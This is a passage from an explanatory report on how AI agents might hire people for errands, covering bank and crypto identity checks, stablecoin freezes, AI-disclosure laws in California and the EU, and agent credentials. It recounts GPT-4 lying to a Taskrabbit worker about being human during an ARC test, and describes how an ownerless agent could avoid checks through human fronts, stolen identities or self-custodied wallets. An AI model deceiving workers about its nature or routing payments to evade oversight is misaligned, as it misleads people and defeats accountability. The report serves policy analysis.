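Both measures need a principal who sets them up and wants them to work, so they do little about a principal who is using the agent to do harm. In that case the card issuer's record of the principal's name is more useful, because it gives investigators someone to question.

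### When the account is in someone else's name

An ownerless agent needs a bank account in a name that is invented, stolen or lent.

A bank has a fair chance of catching an invented person, because no credit history or public record should match the details. Stolen details are harder to catch, since the records do match and the bank has to notice that the applicant is somebody else. The US rule requires banks to have procedures for applicants they never meet, but leaves the content of those procedures to each bank. Judging how well the procedures work requires evidence about fraud.

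An agent with a working card might also keep running after the person who set it up dies or forgets about it. The account would still be in a real person's name and would have passed its identity check years earlier, so the issuer would have no particular reason to check again as long as somebody paid the bills.

When an AI agent pays through a human front, the bank correctly identifies the front. If the bank's terms are like Stripe's, a front who knowingly lends their account breaks those terms, but the bank has to find out before it can act. The front's name stays on file for years, which makes the front easier to catch than the agent and gives some people a reason to refuse the role.

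The rule about people who open accounts for others is more promising when a front doesn't know they are one, because they have no reason to lie if the bank asks whom the account is for. If they named an employer, the bank would have to identify the employer. Asking takes very little effort, but the answer isn't among the four details that the US rule requires.

### Companies and their owners

A company can also hold an account and, unlike an AI agent, is a legal person. A bank may accept documents showing that the company exists, such as its articles of incorporation or a business licence, instead of a passport. The identification rule requires a bank to look at the individuals who control the account only when it judges the customer risky enough and can't verify the customer's identity in other ways.

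According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned about forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. A company run by an AI agent would be an example, and its bank could have a complete file on it without knowing that no human was in charge.

A separate US rule requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. The rule also covers securities and futures brokers and mutual funds, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions*, but its list doesn't include money transmitters. To open a company account, an AI agent with no owner would need to name a human one, which would again mean inventing, stealing or borrowing an identity.

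In February 2026, FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) ended the requirement that banks check a company's owners every time it opens a new account. Banks now have to check when the company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on what they were told, and when their own risk procedures call for it (Mayer Brown, 2026). This saves honest companies some paperwork, but a bank may have out-of-date information about a company that has changed hands and could keep relying on it until something looks wrong.

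The United States has also given up most of its national record of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies through an interim rule, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons. Only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

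Banks still have to do their own checks, even though US companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN. The change hurts investigators who have a US company's name from a marketplace's records but don't know where it banks. They could have looked up its reported owners in FinCEN's database. Now they have to find the bank first or rely on information from the state that registered the company. The database would have only partly solved the problem of human fronts, since a company could report the front as its owner.

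Other changes may make bank checks stricter. FinCEN proposed a new rule in April 2026 for anti-money-laundering programmes at banks and money services businesses. An executive order in May called for stronger customer checks and for regulators to consider the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Under the order, the Treasury had until 20 August to propose changes to the rules on customer due diligence and until 18 November to consider changes to the identification rule, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre. The Treasury had made no proposal by July.

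The order is mainly about immigrants' access to banking, not software. A stricter identification rule could still make it harder to open an account in an invented name, but it wouldn't let a marketplace see whose card it had charged.

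## Does paying in cryptocurrency avoid the checks?

Paying in cryptocurrency can avoid the identity check on the requester, but it usually leaves the check on the worker in place. Software can create a self-custodied wallet without anyone's permission, and no company has to identify the holder when tokens pass from one such wallet to another. The checks happen mostly at exchanges. An AI agent that already holds tokens can pay without using an exchange, but a worker usually needs one to convert the tokens into ordinary money.

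Software derives a self-custodied wallet's address from its secret key. The blockchain, a public record of transfers, shows the address but not the holder's name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, calls self-custodied wallets "unhosted wallets". Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that the standard generally puts duties on the companies in the middle, not on individuals. If two people pay each other directly, neither has to ask for a name, and no company is involved to report a suspicious payment.

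Wallets are also easy to make in bulk. After stealing nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025, North Korean hackers moved the money through more than 125,000 wallets, according to FATF. That was a state operation, but an agent paying for one errand needs only one wallet.

### Following the $118 in stablecoins

In the shop-front photograph example, the worker gets $100 and the requester pays $118. The agent could instead pay in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, either through a marketplace or, to save the fee, by sending the $100 straight to the worker's own wallet.

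| Stage | Through a marketplace | Straight to the worker's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's principal buys the tokens | The exchange has identified the principal | The exchange has identified the principal |
| Or the agent earns the tokens, or someone gives them to it | Nobody has identified the agent's side | Nobody has identified the agent's side |
| The tokens leave the agent's wallet | The marketplace has a username and a wallet address | The worker has a wallet address |
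| The worker receives $100 | The payout company has identified the worker, if the marketplace pays in dollars | Nobody has identified the worker |
| The worker sells the tokens for dollars | Not needed if the marketplace pays in dollars | The exchange has identified the worker |
| The dollars reach the worker's bank | The bank has identified the worker | The bank has identified the worker |

If the principal bought the tokens, an investigator may be able to trace them back to the exchange that sold them and ask it for the buyer's name. This can be quicker than tracing a card payment, because anyone can read the blockchain without a court order. If the agent earned the tokens, it may never have used an exchange, and the worker could be the only person any company has identified.

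An agent might earn tokens by selling services to other software. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, suggests that agents build paid services for other agents to use. On AgenticAiHome, a small marketplace, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) pays agents for their work. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) state that the site collects no identity documents and that anyone can use it with just a wallet.

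Earning enough to pay people is a separate problem. If other software paid an agent five cents per request, the agent would need 2,360 requests to fund one $118 errand, and more to cover its own computing costs. A gift or theft would provide the money faster.

### What a worker's exchange can notice

The exchange where a worker sells tokens can learn something about the person paying, even though its customer is the worker. FATF describes a case from India in which an exchange noticed customers who deposited Tether's stablecoin USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew the rupees to their bank accounts. They did nothing else on the exchange, and their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia. Several had logged in from the same device.

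The exchange tried to telephone them and, after repeated attempts through a messaging service, reached 21, who said they worked in construction, restaurants and similar jobs. Investigators concluded that Indians in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were receiving wages in cash and sending them home through a payment company that used USDT. Location data for 241 users pointed to places in and around scam compounds in Cambodia, including some compounds the investigators had not known about. Indian authorities began action against the payment company in October 2025 and later blocked it in India.

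The investigation started with workers' accounts and led to their workplaces and the company that transferred their pay. But the exchange was working from a pattern across many customers. A person who cashes out $100 once, after photographing a shop, would give it little reason to ask questions, though an agent that paid hundreds of people from the same wallet would be easier to notice.

Workers can also avoid licensed exchanges by selling stablecoins through informal brokers or unlicensed platforms, which may not check anyone's identity. FATF calls this a "critical loophole". An honest worker probably wouldn't look for one just to cash out $100 earned on an errand.

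### Rules about transfers

Many countries have a "travel rule", which requires companies that transfer money to collect identifying details about the sender and recipient and pass them to the next company. FATF wants crypto exchanges to collect these details even when one side of the transfer is a self-custodied wallet. In the photograph example, the worker's exchange would have to ask who sent the tokens, but it would have no easy way to check the answer.

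The US version applies only above a certain amount. About six years ago, FinCEN proposed significantly lowering that threshold for payments that cross the US border and applying the requirement to cryptocurrency. It had withdrawn the proposal by early November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The threshold matters for hiring because an agent that pays many people small amounts for errands may never make a transfer large enough to reach it.

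US exchanges also have lighter duties than banks when a customer signs up. They may count as money transmitters, which must verify identity for certain activities but do not have to run a customer identification programme like a bank's, according to the Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). An exchange may still check every customer's identity, for its own reasons or to satisfy other rules.

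In the EU, a company that exchanges crypto or holds it for customers needs authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. The duties FATF lists for such companies include identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. Only authorised banks and electronic money institutions may issue a stablecoin that tracks a single currency, and they also have anti-money-laundering duties. These rules, too, apply to companies, so they cover an agent's payment only when it passes through a regulated company.

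Small payments can still attract attention. In early 2025 an exchange in France noticed a customer regularly sending small amounts of stablecoin to the same outside wallet for no obvious reason. The exchange's software linked that wallet to addresses under sanctions for financing terrorism, and the exchange reported the customer to the French authorities. It could do this because it knew who its customer was and somebody had already identified the sanctioned addresses. A new wallet belonging to an AI agent would have no history of being identified in this way.

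### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, a US law signed on 18 July 2025, governs stablecoins designed for payments. From 18 January 2027 only authorised companies may issue them, and from 18 July 2028 exchanges and similar businesses may not deal in stablecoins that don't comply, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The Act treats issuers as financial institutions and requires them to identify their account holders.

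Regulators have finished only some of the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on 21 October 2026. It covers reserves, redemption and licensing but leaves money laundering and sanctions for later, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Keely (2026) reported on 19 November, in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, that regulators had sent stablecoin rules, including anti-money-laundering standards, to the White House for final approval.

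The customer identification rule is further behind. FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed it in June 2026 and took comments until 21 August. It was still a proposal in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The law firm Troutman (2026) expects a final version in 2027, with compliance required 12 months later, so the checks may not become mandatory until 2028. FinCEN estimates that the rule would initially cover about 50 issuers.

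Under the proposal, a stablecoin issuer would collect much the same details as a bank, but only from people who deal with it directly. Someone who buys stablecoins from an exchange or receives them from another wallet would not be the issuer's customer, and holding them would not create an account. Asking the issuer to exchange them for dollars could create one, but many issuers deal mainly with exchanges and other large companies. An agent that wants to hire people doesn't need dollars, because it can pay them in stablecoins.

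The regulators considered and rejected a broader duty that would have treated everyone involved in a transfer as the issuer's customer. Issuers would have had to identify people all over the world. But when tokens move between wallets, the issuer is involved only through its smart contract, which doesn't collect the information needed to verify anyone. The regulators called the task "nearly impossible" and thought it might cripple the industry, though they asked for comments on that assessment.

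A Swiss plan suggests that identity checks might be able to cover everyone who holds a particular stablecoin. According to FATF, a Swiss financial institution intends to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin that moves only between wallets on an approved list. A bank or crypto company would verify the holder of each self-custodied wallet before adding it. An AI agent with no owner couldn't get onto the list without a false identity or a person to act as its front.

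However, an agent could use a different stablecoin, and so could any worker who disliked the check. FATF warns that approved lists may drive away people who want privacy. The lists would stop an AI agent from paying people only if most stablecoins that workers accept used them. The US regulators have proposed something very different.

### Wallets made for AI agents

Coinbase announced wallets for AI agents on 11 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. In one of at least two versions, described in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, an agent signs in with a code sent by email and can then hold USDC, trade it and send it to other wallets. An agent with this version could pay a worker directly.

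The other version connects to AI assistants and can pay only for services that accept x402, an open protocol for instant USDC payments over HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages. Software can use x402 to pay for something like a database search without a person entering card details. According to Coinbase, an agent can't use this version to send money to an address of its choice, so it could hire someone only through a marketplace that accepted x402.

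Coinbase claims in *Agentic Wallets* that x402 has handled more than 50 million transactions. Coinbase has an interest in reporting a high figure. The figure counts payments, not agents, and doesn't separate any payments for human work from payments between programs.

Circle also offers wallets for agents. All three wallets have some limits that the owner sets and others that are built into the product.

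| Wallet | What the owner can set | What the provider builds in |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, command-line version | Caps per session and per transaction | Screening for sanctions and high-risk transfers |
| Coinbase, version for AI assistants | Caps per payment and per session | The agent can't change the caps, add funds or pay arbitrary addresses |
| Circle | Spending limits, such as a daily or monthly amount, and lists of allowed or blocked addresses | The agent never sees the wallet's key |

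The owner's limits can be very low. The example limits in Coinbase's *FAQ* are five cents per payment and $5 per session, which wouldn't cover a $118 errand, though the owner could raise them. Circle's *Agent Wallets* lets users limit spending on both ordinary transfers and x402 payments.

Whoever controls the email address for a Coinbase wallet controls the wallet and sets its limits, and that person could instead be an AI agent with no owner. An email address is weak evidence of identity, since requesters on RentAHuman were offering to buy new accounts. A company that offers agent wallets might ask for more proof of identity when someone buys tokens with ordinary money, but the agent could receive its tokens from another wallet.

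The provider screens transfers whether or not the agent has an owner. In the command-line version, Coinbase checks each transfer against US sanctions lists before sending it to the blockchain, and blocks those it considers high-risk. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* calls part of this "Know Your Transaction" screening. The screening covers the transfer and the addresses involved and doesn't require the user's name, so a first payment to an ordinary worker would probably pass.

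Coinbase describes the command-line wallet as self-custodied, but the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, so Coinbase can refuse to send a payment. With a wallet that is self-custodied in the stricter sense, where only the agent has the key, the agent can send the payment itself.

### Services that accept a payment instead of a name

Some services let an agent open an account by paying a small amount in tokens. Helius, which sells software developers access to the Solana blockchain, charges 1 USDC plus a tiny network fee. Registration takes about 30 seconds, according to Helius, and the agent gets a key for using the service. According to its documentation, the wallet's signature on the payment counts as consent, and the process requires no proof of identity. People who sign up through the website use an email address and a wallet, and can start on a free plan.

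Helius sells data services, not human labour, so it has little reason to worry about who is buying. It can still suspend a customer for abuse. The payment probably discourages spam, because 1,000 accounts would cost about $1,000, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for the agent.

A marketplace for human work could register requesters in the same way. It would then have even less information about them than RentAHuman gets from a card payment, since no bank would have a cardholder's name. It might accept that to attract agents, but it would lose a way to trace requesters who cheat its workers.

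AgenticAiHome is a marketplace with escrow that needs little work from a company. Its smart contract holds the money and takes a 1% fee when it pays an agent. The terms describe the site as a protocol with no central authority and list its governing law as "N/A". Mediators can release the money in a dispute, but no court has to enforce their decision. The site was at an early test stage in February 2026, and its terms warned users to risk only what they could afford to lose.

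Workers on such a site would have little protection against a requester who refused to approve a good photograph. Regulators might also reject the claim that nobody is in charge. FATF says that many supposedly decentralised services are decentralised "in name only", and that anyone with enough control over one may have the same duties as an exchange.

### Freezing an agent's tokens

The company that issues a stablecoin can often block particular wallets, because the smart contract that controls the token can contain a list of addresses and reject any transfer to or from them. The issuer doesn't need to know who holds a wallet to block it, so this would work against an AI agent with no owner as well as against a person.

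Most stablecoins have a company that could do this. About 90% were centrally run in mid-2025, according to FATF, and in October 2025 those backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of the market by value. But not every issuer has built in a way to freeze tokens. FATF suggests that freezes of Iranian-linked wallets in mid-2025 may push their owners towards stablecoins that can't be frozen. Issuers may also lose control of tokens that someone moves to another blockchain in a new form.

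Stablecoin issuers usually block a wallet after police contact them or a government puts its owner on a sanctions list. Someone would therefore have to discover that an agent was doing harm and connect it to a wallet address. Workers the agent paid directly could help, because they have the address. By the time the issuer blocks the wallet, the agent may have spent its money or moved it to a new one.

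Freezing a wallet can also cause trouble for the people it has paid. A payment company in Singapore found that two wallets it held had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from an outside wallet. The issuer had blocked that outside wallet, which had received $200,000 from another wallet linked to terrorist financing. Someone who took an innocent job from an agent might face questions from their exchange, although a $100 payment is much less likely to prompt a review.

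FATF's cases show that issuers do block wallets, but individual examples are little evidence of how often issuers succeed. The total value of frozen tokens wouldn't show that either, because nobody knows how much suspicious money the issuers missed.

### How much moves outside the checks

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of crypto that moves between self-custodied wallets. FATF tried to measure it in an earlier review, but the data from different companies differed too much to give definitive figures.

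Part of the difficulty is deciding who controls each address. One person can have many wallets, and companies that analyse blockchains use different categories, which makes their results hard to compare. Most transfers between customers of the same exchange don't appear on the blockchain, so the public record leaves out some activity that exchanges can identify.

In a better-known estimate, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that stablecoins accounted for 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion. This means that criminals who use crypto prefer stablecoins, not that 84% of stablecoin payments are criminal or avoid identity checks. For scale, people traded about $156 billion of stablecoins in a single day in October 2025, though trading volume and illicit transactions aren't directly comparable.

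There is also little data on how many people use stablecoins to buy ordinary things. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors financial risks, has questioned how much of their use is for payments and attributes their growth to trading in other cryptocurrencies. Few of the February postings on RentAHuman listed a price in crypto, even though the site was built for AI agents.

For now, an agent that pays only in crypto would probably have fewer workers to choose from, and most of those it hired would have to identify themselves to get ordinary money. That could change if landlords and shops began to accept stablecoins. FATF has asked governments to watch for this, because a worker who could spend tokens directly might never need to use an exchange.

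## Must an AI tell a worker that it is an AI?

In a safety test that OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 hired a Taskrabbit worker, who asked whether his customer was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies that supply AI agents to design them to disclose that they are AI. An older California law forbids this kind of lie only in some circumstances.

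### The GPT-4 test

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one task in which the model messaged a Taskrabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. The worker then gave the model the solution to the CAPTCHA.

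ARC's testing team, ARC Evals (later METR), published a longer account that shows how much people did. Researchers assigned the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. Besides the Taskrabbit login, they supplied an email address, a phone number, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for clicking and typing and described the result in text.

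The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the model from logging in. The model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then sent the worker a screenshot. He solved it, and he asked his question, half as a joke, only after a second puzzle appeared. He sent the second answer five minutes later, but the puzzle timed out before the model could use it, and the researcher ended the test.

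OpenAI's version leaves out the hint, the hand-operated browser and the timeout, which makes GPT-4 look better at hiring than it was. The omissions matter less to the question of deception, because the hint was about whom to ask and the model came up with the excuse itself. The fake name may have encouraged the excuse, since the model was already posing as Mary before the worker asked anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly describes heavy human scaffolding but still credits the model with a competency for social manipulation.

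ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI presented the exchange as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have lied.

### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. The ban applies only when the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence an election. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or nearly all automated. It holds the bot's user responsible, but users who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable.

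A job offer probably satisfies the commercial part of this test, because the worker is selling a service. The intent part is harder to satisfy. Suppose an agent calling itself Mary offers $100 for a photograph of a shop front. The errand and the money are real, and only the sender's identity is false. A court might find the offer lawful, because a violation requires intent to deceive the worker about the content of the message as well as the sender.

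GPT-4's reply comes closer to breaking the law because the vision impairment was a false reason for the request. But the intent must belong to a "person", which the law defines as a human, a company or another legal entity. ARC's researchers supplied the fake name, but the published transcript contains no instruction to claim a disability. A principal whose agent invents a lie could likewise argue that it lacked the required intent.

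Workers can't sue under California's bot law. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The bot law doesn't require marketplaces to label bots or look for them, and it expressly exempts "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts.

The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have widened the law by adding a duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously, while keeping the intent test. The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The main rule, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, still had its 2018 wording in May 2026.

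California and New York also have newer disclosure laws for companion chatbots. California's law lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. An agent that messages someone about an errand would normally fall outside both laws, because it isn't offering companionship.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. Nobody has to prove an intent to mislead. The duty also applies to providers based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

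An agent's principal has no duty under Article 50(1) unless they are also its provider. A principal who tells someone else's agent to pose as a human therefore doesn't break this rule, though the provider may have broken it by supplying an agent that obeys. California's law instead puts the duty on the user and none on the developer.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things should disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, it should instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The provider must also make sure that the agent discloses this when someone asks, as the Taskrabbit worker did.

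The agent could put a label at the top of an email or say at the start of a phone call that it is an AI. The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, a marking that only software can read, or a vague word like "assistant".

The requirement to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission added the duty to name the principal in its guidelines, which aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A provider that disclosed the AI but not the principal could argue that it had complied.

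#### Exceptions

Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would apply this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". Advertising jobs from AI agents doesn't seem enough for RentAHuman to meet that standard, because people post jobs there too and a worker can't safely assume that a given requester is software.

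Police may use undisclosed AI systems where a law authorises them to investigate crimes. The duty also applies only to direct interaction, so a requester who uses an AI to draft a message doesn't trigger the duty if they properly review the message and send it themselves. The duty still applies if somebody could review the messages but doesn't.

The Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research and, separately, testing before release. The second exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as hiring a Taskrabbit worker who doesn't know about the test. If ARC repeated its test in Europe today, it would need the first exclusion, which might not apply to a model that its developer meant to sell.

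#### Penalties and the 2026 amendment

Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company supplies both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model. If a small company built a hiring agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally handle the case.

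The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this duty. The amendment delayed a different requirement in Article 50, that providers mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Seyfarth's *EU AI Act Transparency Enforcement Starts This Sunday* (2026).

#### One job offer under both laws

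The table applies the two laws to the offer of $100 for a photograph. The entries are interpretations of the laws' text, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| What happens | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an honest offer in a marketplace chat and doesn't mention that it is an AI | Probably lawful | The provider must ensure disclosure |
| The agent makes the same offer by phone | Probably not covered, because the law applies online | The agent must disclose at the start of the call |
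| The worker asks, and the agent claims to be human | Unlawful if its user intended to deceive the worker about the content too | The provider has probably failed in its duty |
| A person reviews the agent's draft and sends it | Probably lawful | No disclosure needed |
| An ownerless agent makes the offer | Nobody to hold liable as the user | The original provider may still be responsible |

The EU rule has an advantage in the last case, because a provider can build disclosure into an agent before anyone uses it, and the agent may keep disclosing after people stop directing it.

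### What a worker could do with the information

Disclosure doesn't prevent an AI from hiring people. The man who assembled Andon Labs' gym guessed that his caller was an AI and did the job anyway. The Taskrabbit worker also went ahead, but GPT-4 had given him a false answer, so his case doesn't show what he would have done if it had told the truth.

RentAHuman's public image hasn't kept workers away either. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the 303 postings in the February sample had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per posting and 7,815 for the most popular one. Postings received about nine applications for every 100 views. The applicants had chosen to join a site known for AI employers, and applying took almost no effort, so workers on an ordinary marketplace might be more cautious.

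None of this evidence comes from an experiment on hiring. A proper test would show workers the same job, randomly with or without an AI label, and compare how many accepted it, how many asked questions and how many reported it.

Disclosure might not prevent a hire even if it deterred most applicants. If nine in ten applicants would withdraw on learning that the requester was an AI, and each decided independently, a posting with 29 applicants would still have about a 95% chance of keeping at least one. Refusals would matter more for a job that needed a rare skill or a person in a particular small town.

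A worker who knows that the requester is an AI can also ask who it is acting for. This could help when an agent has gone beyond its instructions, which identity checks handle badly. If the agent named its principal, the worker could contact that person and might discover that they had never ordered the errand. The message could also alert the principal in time to cancel other jobs.

The same question might protect someone who is about to become a human front without knowing it. A person who is asked to open an account for an "employer" has a good reason to stop if the employer turns out to be software that can't name a company. The question would do little for a worker whose errand looks harmless, because knowing that the employer is an AI doesn't reveal the purpose of the job.

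Workers can report a suspicious request to the marketplace without being told that an AI sent it, but disclosure would help the marketplace decide what to check, such as whether the same account had sent similar requests to other workers. In the EU, a worker could also complain that an agent had denied being an AI, and the chat log would be good evidence.

AI labels may become less useful as they become common. The Commission warns about "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a notice they see everywhere. If most clients hire through AI assistants, nearly every job offer will carry the label, and workers will have little reason to treat it as a warning. The principal's name would then be more useful to them than the label.

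### When the AI won't disclose

The main objection to disclosure rules is that an AI willing to deceive people will also ignore the rules. GPT-4 is a fair example, since it explicitly reasoned in writing about hiding that it was an AI.

The EU rule gives developers a reason to train and instruct an agent, before release, to answer truthfully when someone asks if it is human. They can then test it with thousands of versions of the Taskrabbit worker's question. An authority could run the same test on a finished product without access to its inner workings. This training and testing should make commercial agents less likely to deny being AI, including agents that have exceeded their instructions in other ways.

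Article 50 would do much less about people who build an agent to deceive. The EU's exemption for open-source AI doesn't cover Article 50, and a company that modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new one. But a scammer is unlikely to put their name on an agent, so the authority might have nobody to fine.

Marketplaces could label messages without relying on the agent's honesty, but neither law generally requires them to. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve AI labels and help people detect AI-generated content, but the AI Act doesn't make them liable for failing to. A marketplace that supplies its own agent, however, may count as a provider under the Act. Upwork probably would when its agent Uma interviews someone in the EU for a client.

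RentAHuman marked nearly every requester as "human", but it had enough information to label roughly which postings came from software. Its server gives each requester an identifier based on how they logged in, and requesters can't choose it. The site could therefore have labelled the 99 postings that came through software channels "posted by software". That label would sometimes have been wrong, but it would have been more accurate than the one workers saw.

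A worker can't learn from a label like that who the principal is. Under the Commission's guidelines the agent should name the principal, but a dishonest agent could name a real company that knows nothing about the agent. The worker could call the company to check, but that is a lot to ask of someone earning $100 for a photograph.

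## Can an AI agent carry an identity that others can verify?

An AI agent can carry a signed credential that states whom it acts for and what it may do. A marketplace that checked these credentials would notice if an agent falsely claimed to work for a company, because the company's signature would be missing. However, most credential schemes are new and voluntary, and an agent without a credential can often pose as a human.

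### One hire with a credential

Agent credentials rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed a file and that it hasn't changed since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building agent credentials on OpenID Connect, a technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose a principal wants her agent to hire people for errands and will let it spend $200 over one week. Under the proposal, a hire would go roughly like this:

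1. The principal logs in with an issuer, an organisation that the marketplace trusts to know who she is. The issuer signs a statement of her identity.
2. She registers her agent with the issuer, and the agent gets an identifier of its own.
3. She signs a permission, called a delegation token. It refers to her identity statement and the agent's identifier, and it says that this agent may spend up to $200 on errands until next Friday. It also gives an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
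4. The agent asks the marketplace for a photograph of a shop front, at $118 with the fee, and sends all three files.
5. The marketplace checks the signatures, the spending limit, the type of job and the date, and whether the principal has withdrawn the permission. If any check fails, it refuses the job.

The agent also has to prove that the files belong to it, or anyone who copied them could use them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of technical standards for agents, describes one solution. The agent signs each request with its own secret key, so a stolen file is useless without the key.

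The issuer might be a bank or a government, but South and colleagues also allow a link to an email account. A marketplace that accepted such a link would learn little about the principal.

#### Checking the limits

If the agent asks for a second photograph at $118, the total would be $236, which is over the $200 limit, so the marketplace refuses. But if the agent takes the same permission to another marketplace, that marketplace sees only a request for $118, which is under the limit. Somebody has to keep a running total across marketplaces, and the company that releases the money is probably best placed to do it.

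A limit such as "errands only" is harder to check than an amount or a date. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as which websites or accounts an agent may use. A language model can misread a plain-English instruction, and a stranger can trick the model. The principal could still write her instructions in plain English, have an AI turn them into formal rules, and approve the rules before they take effect.

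A marketplace with an errands category could limit an AI agent to hiring within it. That would stop the agent from hiring a software engineer, but it wouldn't show whether someone wanted a photograph of a building to check an address or to plan a burglary.

#### Acting for someone or pretending to be them

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, published by the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OpenID Connect, recommends that agents carry a permission naming both the user and the agent instead of logging in as the user. A marketplace could then accept a $600 job from a user but refuse the same job from her agent.

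This would help when an agent exceeds its instructions. It only works if the principal doesn't also give the agent her password, because an agent with the password can log in as her and ignore the $200 limit.

She may also want to stop the agent before the week is over. If the marketplace asks the issuer about each hire, it will learn that she has withdrawn her permission, though perhaps too late for a worker who has already set out. Withdrawing permission is harder when an agent passes part of its job to other agents. Some kinds of token let an agent hand on a narrower permission without contacting the issuer, and the OpenID Foundation's paper describes withdrawing permission from all of those agents as "largely unsolved". Limiting how many times an agent can use a permission is a partial remedy, because a permission that is good for one hire can do little damage even if the withdrawal arrives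 late.

Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that would let every service trace such a chain back to the person who started it. A marketplace might therefore know which agent is requesting the photograph but not who the agent is acting for.

#### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential identifies an agent but doesn't predict what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with a valid credential can still act outside its instructions, either by mistake or because someone has planted instructions in a message it reads. In the example, such an agent could misspend $200, or more if it used the permission at several marketplaces and nobody kept a running total.

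Software is also easy to copy, and a marketplace can't tell apart two copies of an agent that share a key unless the key is locked inside specific hardware. Some researchers have proposed including a fingerprint of the AI model in the credential, so that changing the model would invalidate the credential. This could reveal that someone had swapped the model, but not that someone had tricked it.

### Tracing an agent afterwards

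Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare linking an agent to a person or company with putting a licence plate on a car. A trusted intermediary could keep the person or company's name private and release it for legal action, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. The worker who photographs the shop might see only that a real person is responsible for the request.

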